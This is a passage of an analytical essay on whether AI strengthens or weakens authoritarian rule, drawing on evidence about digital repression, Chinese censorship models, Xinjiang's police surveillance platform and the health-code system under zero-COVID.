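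We would expect this pattern if stronger regimes simply buy more technology. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have oil money, and China has a powerful party. All three score high on digital repression but might have lasted just as long without it. Comparing each regime with its own past removes these fixed advantages, and the apparent benefit of digital repression then disappears. The evidence against an effect is also thin, since the data contain only 41 collapses and a regime's score may change little in 17 years.

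The size of the effect on protests supports the same conclusion. Suppose digital repression reduces protests by 5 points in 58, or about 9 percent, and reduces the number of regimes brought down by protest by the same proportion. Since protest accounts for 10 of 44 falls, the annual risk of collapse would drop from 3.7 to about 3.6 percent. If the same reduction also applied to all 19 regimes that lost power through elections, the risk would drop to about 3.5 percent. Both drops are much smaller than the 1.3-point gap between more and less repressive regimes. Either digital repression protects rulers mostly in some other way, or the more repressive regimes were already safer. The calculation would understate the benefit if digital repression is especially good at stopping the largest protests.

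Some individual cases also count against the durability camp. Tunisia had the third-highest digital repression score of 89 regimes, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and was the first to fall in the Arab Spring. Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria were among the top twenty, and all three lost their rulers between 2019 and 2024. Steven Feldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, lists Sudan, Armenia and The Gambia as countries where online protest movements won, though he thinks such victories have become less likely. A few falls don't refute a claim about averages, but they show that regimes with high scores can still fall.

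### The reply from the brittleness camp

People who expect AI to make dictatorships brittle have to accept that it probably helps police prevent ordinary local protests, and many do. In *Strong Yet Brittle*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy grants that digital authoritarianism has strengths but predicts that it will also become a regime's "Achilles' Heel". On this view, cameras stop people from showing their anger but don't make them less angry.

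That view and its opposite are both consistent with everything Beraja and colleagues found, because they did not measure what people privately thought. Cameras also raise the tipping points in Kuran's model, so those who argue that AI makes dictatorships brittle need a further reason why suppressing protests would harm the regime.

The best available argument that preventing protests could hurt Beijing comes from Beraja and colleagues' defense of their own data. They cite Peter Lorentzen's argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing find out what local governments are hiding from it. If he is right, a prefecture that uses AI to prevent protests may also keep the central government from learning about an illegal land seizure or unpaid wages until the problem has spread, even as the local police record a success. But Beijing has other ways to learn about such problems, including petitions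 and the surveillance data itself, and no one has shown that prefectures with more police AI are worse governed.

The Chinese data also contain a small piece of evidence against brittleness. Beraja and colleagues found that police AI reduced unrest most when conditions favored it. If the technology only delayed unrest, prefectures with a lot of it might instead do well in calm periods and badly when conditions favored unrest. But the conditions in the study were ordinary variations in the weather, a much milder test than a bank collapse or a lost war.

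## Censorship models trained on self-censored posts

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University (not the Yang who ran the Beijing experiment with Chen), studied censorship software rather than cameras, and his data include political crises, not just changes in the weather. Farrell cited his study as firmer evidence for the brittleness case.

Chinese law requires internet companies to censor what their users post. They have generally used lists of forbidden keywords. Software checks every post against the list and deletes matches or passes them to an employee, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. Users can learn to avoid the listed words, so a list alone misses many sensitive posts. The large platforms now also use machine learning models trained on past posts to score new ones for political sensitivity.

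### What Yang tested

Yang's argument starts with self-censorship. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed 526 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and documented how they hold back and how they get around the censors. If people write fewer sensitive posts, a model has fewer examples to learn from. Yang and Roberts (2023) call this the authoritarian data problem in an article of that name.

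To test the idea, Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a real political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which Farrell does not name. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately the AI censored. This effect was larger during political crises. Yang then simulated two remedies. Training the model on much more data of the same kind made a negligible difference, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, which China blocks, improved its accuracy significantly.

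An early abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Yang's later abstract, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports the same findings. Neither abstract gives the size of any effect. Farrell's summary doesn't either, and it also leaves out how Yang decided which posts the model should have caught. A censor would hardly notice if accuracy fell from 95 to 93 percent, but a fall from 95 to 60 percent in the week of an uprising could endanger the regime. The argument that AI makes dictatorships brittle depends on an effect closer to the second.

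The early abstract describes crises as times when people "reveal their true preferences". A commenter on Farrell's post, steven t johnson, objected that scholars do not generally accept this. Yang's result doesn't depend on that claim, because a model makes more mistakes when new posts differ from the ones it was trained on, whether people have become honest or are following a crowd.

### Why missing examples matter

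Suppose a censorship model looks only for the phrase "our savings" and deletes posts containing it if human censors deleted more than half of such posts in the past year. In a year of fairly open discussion, 100 posts use the phrase, and the censors delete 60 of them for accusing a local bank of theft. Because 60 percent is above the threshold, the model starts deleting every new post that contains the phrase.

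Now suppose the police arrest some of the people who complained. The next year only 50 posts use the phrase "our savings", nearly all of them questions about interest rates, and the censors delete one. The company retrains the model, which now gives posts with the phrase a 2 percent chance of needing deletion. It lets all 50 through and agrees with the censors on 49, so it appears accurate. Then the bank fails, a thousand furious depositors write about "our savings", and the model lets all their posts through.

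Ten times as much data from the quiet year would contain 500 posts and 10 deletions, so the score would still be 2 percent. If the company instead added 100 posts by Chinese speakers abroad to the original 50, and 90 of them were angry enough for a censor to delete, the score would rise to 91 out of 150, or about 61 percent. The model would then delete the depositors' posts, but it would also delete the questions about interest rates.

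The company could instead set the model to delete every post that scores above 1 percent. This would stop the depositors too, but in quiet times the model would delete 49 harmless posts for every sensitive one. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a ruler who uses any predictive system must choose between these two kinds of error, and that China has swung between tightening and abrupt loosening as a result. A real model uses thousands of signals rather than one phrase, so it would rarely fail as completely as the one in this example.

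Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing data. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows that they can correct the distortion in a text classifier if they know the distortion rates. Outside researchers struggle to estimate these rates for China, because Beijing's aims change and the platforms, which want traffic, do not fully comply with its demands. Platforms have an advantage because they can keep the posts they delete and use them as examples of what to delete. But they have no record of the posts that people were too afraid to write, so fear should damage the model more than deletion does. Yang found that accuracy fell with earlier censorship as well as with repression, perhaps because people stop writing such posts after theirs are deleted.

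### How much foreign data helps

Yang's Twitter result suggests that regimes could easily reduce the bias by using posts from Twitter, and they have good reason to try. How much this would help is disputed. Farrell reports a clear improvement, but cautions that Chinese speakers abroad do not have the same conversation that people in China would have without censorship. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he writes that the coded language of Weibo may not resemble posts on Twitter, and that foreign data did not make up for the bias in academic simulations.

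Yang's position is somewhere between the two. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) wrote that data from democracies could make censorship more efficient, but that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the problem. All of these claims could be true, because a model can improve significantly and still do much worse than it would if people in China spoke freely. Farrell and Law mainly disagree about how much of that gap is left, and we would need the effect sizes to settle that.

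There is also far less Chinese text from open platforms than from controlled ones because, as Yang points out, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Those who write on open platforms are mostly emigrants or people willing to evade the firewall, and they may not complain about the same things as a depositor in Henan.

Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that the regime cannot collect examples of coded dissent. This could backfire, because self-censorship removes plain criticism of the government from Weibo, and plain criticism on Western platforms may give the censors the examples they lack.

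### Whether language models have overtaken the result

The strongest objection to Yang's experiment is that the technology has changed. The company's model existed by 2023 and was probably narrower than the large language models behind today's chatbots, which are trained on enormous collections of text. A language model may recognize an accusation of theft without having seen a deleted Weibo post. It can also follow instructions, so when a new slogan appears, a censor could describe it in a sentence rather than collect thousands of examples.

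Some Chinese censors appear to be moving toward using language models. TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for training one to find sensitive content. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that such a model would make control much more efficient and more fine-grained than keyword filters and manual review.

Tests on coded Chinese show that language models still miss a lot. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, in which the writers had replaced words with similar-sounding ones. Half of the comments were offensive. One read "This building is sheltered from the wind", which in Chinese sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the best overall score, missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly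 flagged 19 of the harmless ones. Models without built-in reasoning did worse when asked to work step by step, because they carefully explained the harmless surface meaning.

The same study also gives reasons to expect progress. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, missed 145 offensive comments, and the largest missed 104, though it also flagged more harmless ones. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o each comment together with its pronunciation in Roman letters, its misses fell from 141 to 125 without any new training data.

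A benchmark of coded language in Chinese reviews, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), compared newer commercial models with two small open ones. On ambiguous homophones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found 61 percent of the cases, while the small models found 23 and 27 percent. But at least a third of what the two commercial models flagged was wrong. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) added a general list of the ways people disguise meaning to the prompts of three language models. The list worked better than four existing lists or no list, both on English-language platforms and, without adaptation, on 800 Chinese reviews.

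These results support the durability camp, since larger models and better instructions both helped. But they are weak evidence about political censorship, because Guo and colleagues tested insults and the other Chinese tests used reviews. Someone who risks arrest has more reason to disguise a post well than someone complaining about a meal, and will change the disguise once it stops working. On the other hand, better models are now available than the ones tested. Cost may matter more than either point, because a platform that checks every post needs a cheap model, such as GPT-5-mini.

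Censorship could also weaken the language models themselves. Margaret Roberts told Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that a government relying on AI that "doesn't do politics very well" might undermine its own censorship. She and Yang had earlier found, in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), that language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, learned very different associations with words such as "democracy" than tools trained on Chinese Wikipedia. A company could avoid this problem by training a separate moderation model on uncensored text.

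### The people who still check

Human reviewers make up for some of what the models miss. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concludes that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship tools to smaller companies. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, the researchers found that the system still depends on people for political and cultural judgment. They expect this dependence to shrink.

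In the usual arrangement, as Law describes it, software scans everything first and people decide the ambiguous cases. This works well if the software is less confident about the posts it is likely to misclassify. In the invented example, the model gave the depositors' posts a high probability of being harmless, so it would not have sent them to a reviewer. Reviewers would have found out from complaints, their own reading or the police, after the posts had spread.

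Reviewers can also run out of time. Law expects unrest to put the system at risk of overload, and he thinks a weak economy could leave too little money for reviewers. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. But that figure covers public security in general, and internet companies pay for much of the content review themselves. It is also unclear whether AI will reduce the reviewers' workload. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, pointed out in the interview with Truex that language models help governments sort information but also produce much more of it to sort.

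One of Law's examples shows how quickly censors can suppress a new topic. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about "150 years old" spiked on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them. One WeChat user found that a private joke about immortality had never reached his colleague, and another user who tested the phrase got the same result. The delay somewhat embarrassed the government. A similar delay might do more harm if the posts told people where to gather, but censors would also watch for those posts more closely than for jokes about Xi's age.

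### Censoring posts and finding organizers

Yang tested whether software can recognize sensitive posts, not whether it can find the people who organize protests. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied a commercial censorship system from a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. Yet they concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which complements China's other methods of control. A system that often misjudges individual posts may still accurately profile someone who has written thousands of them.

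Truex suspects that the blind spot extends to surveillance, because China may have too few active dissidents for software to learn what one looks like. This is a problem for software that tries to predict who will become a dissident. It matters less when the police already know one organizer and can look for the others by tracking that person's calls and travel.

Yang's result supports the brittleness camp only if the posts that a model misses in a crisis change what people do. In Kuran's model they could, by pushing some readers past their tipping points. Yang measured the software's failure but not this effect. A government that saw the effect happening could also take the cruder step of cutting off internet access, as many authoritarian governments do during upheavals, although this disrupts business and shows everyone that something is wrong.

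## Police data on movement, phones and purchases in Xinjiang

People who are too afraid to write honest posts still have to travel, make phone calls and buy petrol. The durability camp thinks rulers can use passively collected data on such behavior to get around the dictator's dilemma. The best place to check this is Xinjiang, in the far northwest of China, where the police collect this data more extensively than anywhere else in the country.

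Xinjiang is home to most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. In 2009 Uyghur rioters in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. The government responded with harsh limits on religious practice and, from 2017, with mass detention. By 2019 it was holding up to a million people in what it called vocational training centers.

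### What the platform collects

The police combine their records in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor supplied. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organization obtained a copy of the phone app that gives officers instructions from the platform, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) labels its findings as proven, assumed or unclear. It lists as proven that headquarters sends data on electricity use to the app. Neither organization could examine the central system.

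Checkpoints read identity cards and scan faces, and some of the machines also collect identifying codes from people's phones without their knowledge. Cameras and devices that detect nearby wifi equipment provide more location data. Since July 2016 drivers have had to swipe an identity card before buying petrol, so the platform can compare the person at the pump with the car's registered owner. It also seems to use records of parcel deliveries. Officers who visit homes add details such as height, blood type, bank account and religious practice. The Intercept (2021) found e-commerce and banking records in a leaked Urumqi police database, alongside millions of text messages and call records.

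The rules for flagging people look simple. Human Rights Watch describes much of the system as statements of the form "if a, then b". An officer has to investigate if someone other than the owner is driving a car, if a phone disappears from the network, or if a household uses an unusual amount of electricity. For electricity use, the officer picks a reason from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The app also lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Officers may have to question someone just because a relative has a new phone number.

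James Mulvenon, an American expert on classified Chinese documents, thinks the system is much more advanced, a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. The code fits the simpler description better, at least for the instructions that reached officers in late 2017. The central system may have done more. If it did not, Xinjiang is good evidence of how useful behavioral records are to police, but weak evidence of what frontier AI could do with them.

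### What happened to the people it flagged

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, leaked documents that include four bulletins about the platform from June 2017. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon, who examined them for ICIJ, found that they exactly matched the templates for classified Chinese documents.

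ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) covers one week, 19 to 25 June 2017, in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons". Local officials then reported what they had done about them:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
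| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The shares and the last row are calculated from the bulletin's totals. Some prefecture figures in the English translation don't add up to those totals, but ICIJ reports the same totals for names flagged and for the two kinds of detention.

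The bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Even if officials had cleared all 419 people it leaves unaccounted for, that would be fewer than 2 percent of those flagged. Officials detained about two-thirds of the people on the list, and 89 percent of the 18,485 whose cases had an outcome. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials had judged almost everyone on the list fit for detention, which is close to right for the cases with an outcome but too strong for the whole list.

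Police also used the platform to narrow down very large groups. ICIJ's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2019) describes a search that began with 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. Analysts compared them with lists of unauthorized imams, past detainees, people who had gone abroad and associates of all these groups, which left 40,557 for officers to check one by one. Anyone the officers could not clear of suspicion was to go to "concentrated training", so the software's main contribution was to select the people who would be detained unless cleared.

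Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyzes a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. It found that the authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for detaining only about 10 percent of them, and accused none of that group of violence. Others were detained for studying the Quran without permission, having no fixed address or being young. The platform had flagged one woman, Ms. T, for four calls from a foreign number, which Human Rights Watch called and reached her sister. Her entry gave the length of each call to the second.

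### How far people can hide

The case for behavioral records is strongest where people can't hide their behavior without disrupting their ordinary lives. Someone who drives to work, for example, can't easily avoid petrol stations. The records also reveal connections that people would not volunteer, such as those shown by Ms. T's calls.

Trying to avoid surveillance can itself attract police attention. A woman living abroad, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said an official rang her mother and accused the mother of lying about how long she had had her phone number. Frightened, the mother bought a new SIM card with her son's identity card and used it to call Aylin. Two days later the authorities detained both mother and son. ICIJ's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts three or more times with the same identity card, and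 orders local officials to review them all and report on detentions within three days. On the Aksu list, repeatedly switching off a phone was among the grounds for detention.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue the opposite, using Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. When police watch keywords, journeys or friendships, people start to avoid whatever gets them flagged. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or go back to meeting in person. Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some activists in Moscow painted their faces to confuse face recognition.

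Both processes occur, and which one is stronger may depend on how many people take part. If ten people in a town of 10,000 leave their phones at home on the day of a banned meeting, the police can visit all ten. If 3,000 do, the police learn very little from a missing phone and can't visit everyone in time. Like protest in Kuran's model, hiding is dangerous for the first few and safer for those who follow. The police have an advantage as long as they can punish the first few quickly, as they did in Xinjiang.

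But successful punishment also destroys information. Bulletin No. 9 reports that the number of people in daily contact with foreign countries fell below ten after the authorities blocked networks and removed forbidden software. Officials presented this as an achievement, but it left them with almost no calls from which to learn who still had ties abroad. The Urumqi database shows that the authorities also tracked a fall in mosque attendance, which they credited to their own policies. The figures could not show whether fewer people believed. Once people know that the police are counting, they can falsify their behavior just as they falsify their opinions. Behavioral data are least distorted by self-censorship when people do not know which behavior will get them into trouble.

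Even accurate records show only what people do under present conditions. In Granovetter's example, someone who would join a protest after one other person and someone who would wait for two may drive the same route to the same job every day. Mapping friendships may help the police somewhat, since people often follow those they know. In 2017 a new laboratory in Urumqi, which the platform's makers set up with the police, gave grants for research that used phone and checkpoint data to study how people interact. Human Rights Watch thinks the aim was to predict both everyday life and resistance. Predictions of resistance would be hard to test without an uprising, which the police try to prevent.

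### How officials distort the records

Machines can record a journey automatically, but in Xinjiang officials had to explain why it looked odd, and they had reasons to give false explanations. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the police at first arrested people for spreading terrorist videos, funding a banned group or rioting. Later every locality had an arrest quota, and this quota, rather than the software, determined how many people were labelled dangerous. To meet it, officers picked up drunkards, street fighters and lazy people and called them extremists.

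The data then became distorted in the opposite direction. Officers had more people to check than they could manage, and the same official said nobody was doing the work properly any more, whether out of conscience or tiredness. When the platform lost track of a villager, officers went to his home and asked whether he had been working in the fields in the past few days. If he said yes, they recorded that all was well. The app scored officials on their tasks and logged their location when they filed a report, so a superior could confirm that a visit had taken place but not that anyone had asked serious questions.

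Some of the passive data were also wrong from the start. Bulletin No. 14 describes problems with phones registered under false names, people who had moved away, and people using the identity cards of the dead. The app let officers record that a missing person had left Xinjiang, which suggests that the platform did not receive records from the rest of China. More computing power might catch some of these errors, and a national database would probably supply the missing records. The invented alibis are harder to detect, because the false entry agrees with what the villager would say.

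### The calibration dilemma

Police who score people for risk face the same tradeoff as censors who score posts. A low threshold flags many innocent people, which causes resentment and wastes police time, while a high threshold misses real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that having officers check every flag does not solve the dilemma, because the checks create a bottleneck and remove much of the speed that made automation attractive.

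The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Let *p* be the share of the population who are threats, *D* the share of threats that the system flags, and *E* the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who really are threats is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*E*)

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and the system correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of innocent people. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people, so only about 1 percent of those flagged would be threats. Raising the threshold for flagging someone reduces false alarms but misses more threats. If the system then flagged only 0.1 percent of innocent people and 60 percent of threats, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, catch 60 threats and miss the other 40.

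Better AI can change this result, despite Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim, because it can lower *E* without lowering *D*. If it still catches 99 of the 100 threats but wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of the innocent, there are about 100 false alarms, and about half of the people flagged are threats. As a rule of thumb, a flag is as likely to be right as wrong once the false-alarm rate falls to about the share of threats in the population. The threshold still involves a trade-off, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, but the trade-off can shrink until a police force hardly notices it.

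Two mediocre tests could achieve the same result. If the police ran a second test, also 99 percent accurate, on the 10,098 people the first one flagged, about 98 threats and 100 innocent people would remain. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. In Xinjiang the second test was a visit by an officer who already knew that the platform had flagged the person, and who might have a quota to fill or a shift to finish.

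The figure of 0.01 percent is hypothetical. Neither the bulletins nor the app contains a measured false-alarm rate for the platform, and its operators probably could not have measured one. To do so, they would have had to release some of the people flagged and see what they did. But officials detained most of them, and software trained on those detentions would learn to imitate the officials.

A search of phones in Urumqi comes closest to a real test of the arithmetic. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analyzed leaked results from an app that the police had forced residents to install. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times for any of about 50,000 forbidden files. It recognized each file by a unique digital signature, so it hardly ever mistook one file for another. It found matches on about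 1,400 phones, or 0.12 percent.

Only about 4 percent of those phones, some 56, held files that called for violence. Even if all their owners were threats, which is unlikely, that is about one in every 21,000 phones searched. The true number may be higher, because 48 percent of the flagged phones held files that Human Rights Watch could not identify. About 42 percent held violent or gruesome material, including footage of killings by drug cartels, and 12 percent held common religious material such as Quran readings. The search made almost no technical errors, yet most of the people it caught were probably harmless because of what was on the list of forbidden files. More accurate software would not have fixed this, because it would have used the same list.

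### Detaining the innocent on purpose

The phone search may have worked very well by the police's own standard, since they wanted to find people with Quran recordings as well as people with bomb manuals. *The Role of AI in China's Crackdown on Uighurs*, an article carried by the Central Tibetan Administration, argues that the number of people in the camps suggests the Chinese state was not interested in precision, and that such a state doesn't need AI. The first claim fits the evidence from Xinjiang. The second overlooks that the police still have to find the people they want, stop them at checkpoints and watch them after their release, and the platform helped with all of this.

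False positives weaken a regime only if they cause it problems, and in Xinjiang the problems were bearable. The 24,412 names from one week were about one for every eight of the 200,000 officials the region had sent out since 2014 to visit and monitor residents, though those officials were spread across all of Xinjiang and had other work. Officials were exhausted, and the authorities worried that constant use of a device for copying phones was alienating the public. But the detentions continued, and in 2019 the government claimed that there had been no terrorist attack for three years.

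This is a serious problem for the brittleness camp, but it may not apply outside Xinjiang. The 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there make up less than 1 percent of China's population, and the state could send in police and money from elsewhere. If a system with a 1 percent false-alarm rate covered all 1.4 billion people in China, it would flag about 14 million innocent people, most of them from the majority the party depends on for soldiers, police and taxes. The calibration dilemma therefore matters most when a regime watches its own supporters. The technology appears to be spreading to other minorities. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the contractor behind the platform had built one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, the region with the highest concentration of Hui Muslims.

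### The panopticon bluff

Surveillance can also work because people believe they are being watched. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Inmates would never know when he was looking, so they would behave as if he always were. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI gives autocrats the same benefit, since people who believe the software sees everything censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor. They call this the panopticon bluff. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the software make mistakes, and they cite research on "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to defer to an algorithm after watching it err.

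The digital rights group EFF had also asked how much of the surveillance in Xinjiang worked and how much was "security theater", which was often unclear. A researcher then found an unsecured database of tracking records online. It convinced EFF that the surveillance was real, but also raised doubts about the competence of the people running it.

Mistakes may not weaken this kind of fear. A man from Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that people were afraid because nobody knew which apps or files were forbidden. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data for social control, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was part of how state terror works, because "you don't know when you're not OK". If she is right, a wrongful arrest makes people more careful. Algorithm aversion is a poor guide here because it concerns people who are free to ignore an algorithm's advice, while Uyghurs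 have to pass the checkpoint even if they know the platform is crude.

The bluff is more likely to fail where punishment is mild or police are few, because people there mainly fear being noticed. People in Xinjiang also feared the camps. Alim, another former detainee, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release. The police advised him to stay away from public places. After he set off a second alarm, at a checkpoint, he spent the next weeks at home, where the platform would have had very little to record.

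## China's zero-COVID controls and their abrupt end

Xinjiang's police mostly watched a minority, but China's pandemic controls restricted almost everyone, including the Han majority on whom the party depends. From January 2020 the government tried to stamp out every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, a policy known as zero-COVID. Officials enforced it partly through a phone app that determined where people could go. In late November 2022 people protested in dozens of cities, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the controls.

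### The health code

Residents carried a health code, a QR code on their phones that was green, yellow or red. Green allowed a person to travel and enter public places, yellow restricted movement, and red could stop someone from leaving home. The code drew on PCR tests, which people took every few days, and on location records, created when they scanned a posted code to enter a station or take a taxi. If a test came back positive, officials could use the location records to find people who had been nearby and change their codes too. The rules reserved red for infected people and their close contacts, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. To stay green, people had to keep up with regular tests (Xu 2023, *China's Changing COVID-19 Policies*).

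Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "AI-enforced control", but the rules that Sixth Tone describes are simple cutoffs, like the "if a, then b" instructions in Xinjiang. The case is therefore better evidence about automated control of a whole population than about AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian also write that the screening produced false positives, and that people with red codes went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

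### Red codes for bank customers

In 2022 four banks in Henan province froze their customers' accounts amid a suspected fraud. In June, customers who planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their health codes had turned red. Some customers' codes turned red when they scanned in at the city's main station. The Christian Science Monitor's *Frozen bank accounts and unfinished homes* describes a man whose code turned red while he was still at home in Wuhan, in the next province.

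The city's party discipline office investigated after depositors complained online and to journalists. It found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom got them when they scanned a code at a site, according to Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Two senior members of the city's pandemic command had made the decision. One was also deputy secretary of the party committee that oversees the police and courts, and the other ran the local Communist Youth League. They had a big data firm make the change, Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* reported. The party punished five people. In July some depositors' codes turned red again, and the authorities blamed a change of computer systems.

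The software worked correctly, and someone with access and a list of names could use it to keep more than a thousand angry people away from a protest before it began, which is what the durability camp expects of such systems. But the misuse was easy to detect, because healthy people in different provinces, with only their banks in common, compared their codes on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The episode also shows how officials can distort automatic records. The database presumably listed 1,317 healthy people as health risks, and the investigators learned the truth from public complaints.

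### From the bridge to the blank pages

For about two years the controls kept most of the country free of COVID. Then Omicron, a far more contagious variant, reached Shanghai in March 2022. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) reports that city officials first tried short lockdowns of single neighborhoods, until pressure from Beijing led to a harsh lockdown that lasted about two months. By May, according to Bloomberg figures that Thornton cites, the authorities had dismissed, demoted or otherwise punished more than 4,000 local officials over 51 outbreaks.

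In October, a few days before the congress that gave Xi a third term as party leader, a man hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing demanding food instead of tests, a vote instead of a leader, and Xi's resignation. Police soon removed the banners, but people wrote the slogans in public toilets and sent them to strangers' iPhones on the subway. In response, Beijing's police made photocopy shops register customers' real names and had the iPhone's setting for receiving files from anyone switch off after ten minutes.

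On 11 November the government issued the "Twenty Measures", which replaced city-wide lockdowns with smaller ones and shortened quarantine. Local officials who had seen colleagues punished for outbreaks did not know whether to trust the change, and several cities soon locked down again. Many residents did not trust it either, and when a rumor spread that the city of Shijiazhuang would reopen first, parents kept their children home from school.

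On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. The Uyghur Times put the toll at 44. The authorities had kept the building under lockdown for over a hundred days, although they classed the area as low-risk. Thornton writes that someone had welded the exits shut. Officials denied this and blamed the victims' poor "self-rescue skills". Police collect more data in Xinjiang than in any other region of China, but the day after the fire crowds marched in several districts of Urumqi, and the local party secretary promised to ease the lockdown.

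Students elsewhere held vigils. In Nanjing, after her university allegedly removed posters about the victims, one woman stood holding a blank sheet of paper. A video of her spread, and people copied the gesture, which gave the White Paper protests their name. Protests and vigils took place in at least 39 cities over the weekend of 26 and 27 November. Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022) estimated that tens of thousands of people took part and counted some 75 campuses, while Thornton counts more than 200. In Shanghai, some protesters called for Xi and the party to step down. When police in Beijing told a crowd to stop demanding an end to lockdowns, it chanted for more lockdowns instead. A filter that looks for forbidden words would struggle to detect either the blank sheets or the Beijing chant.

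The "Ten Measures" of 7 December ended most of the system. People no longer needed a negative test to use public transport, and those with mild cases could stay at home instead of going to a quarantine center.

### Why the policy ended

Omicron had made the controls far less effective. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’* (Goldberg, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that infections were already doubling every 4.7 days between 28 October and 11 November, while the strict rules still applied. Michael Ryan, head of emergencies at the World Health Organization, also said that the explosion in cases began long before the easing (Medical Xpress, *China COVID 'explosion' began before restrictions eased*, 2022). But a modeling study from November 2022, *Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China*, found that tighter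 limits on movement and repeated mass testing could still contain Omicron, so the decision to give up was partly about cost.

The political scientist Minxin Pei, in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (2023), attributes about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) of extra health spending in 2022 to the policy. That was less than 1 percent of all public spending, but local governments paid most of it, and their revenue from land sales and similar sources dropped by nearly 27 percent in the first eight months of the year. In early November, temporary lockdown workers in Shanghai marched to demand unpaid wages, according to Global Voices' *China faces a rough road ahead for ending its zero-COVID policies* (2022). The wider economy barely grew in the second quarter, and a survey of manufacturers showed contraction in every month from August to November.

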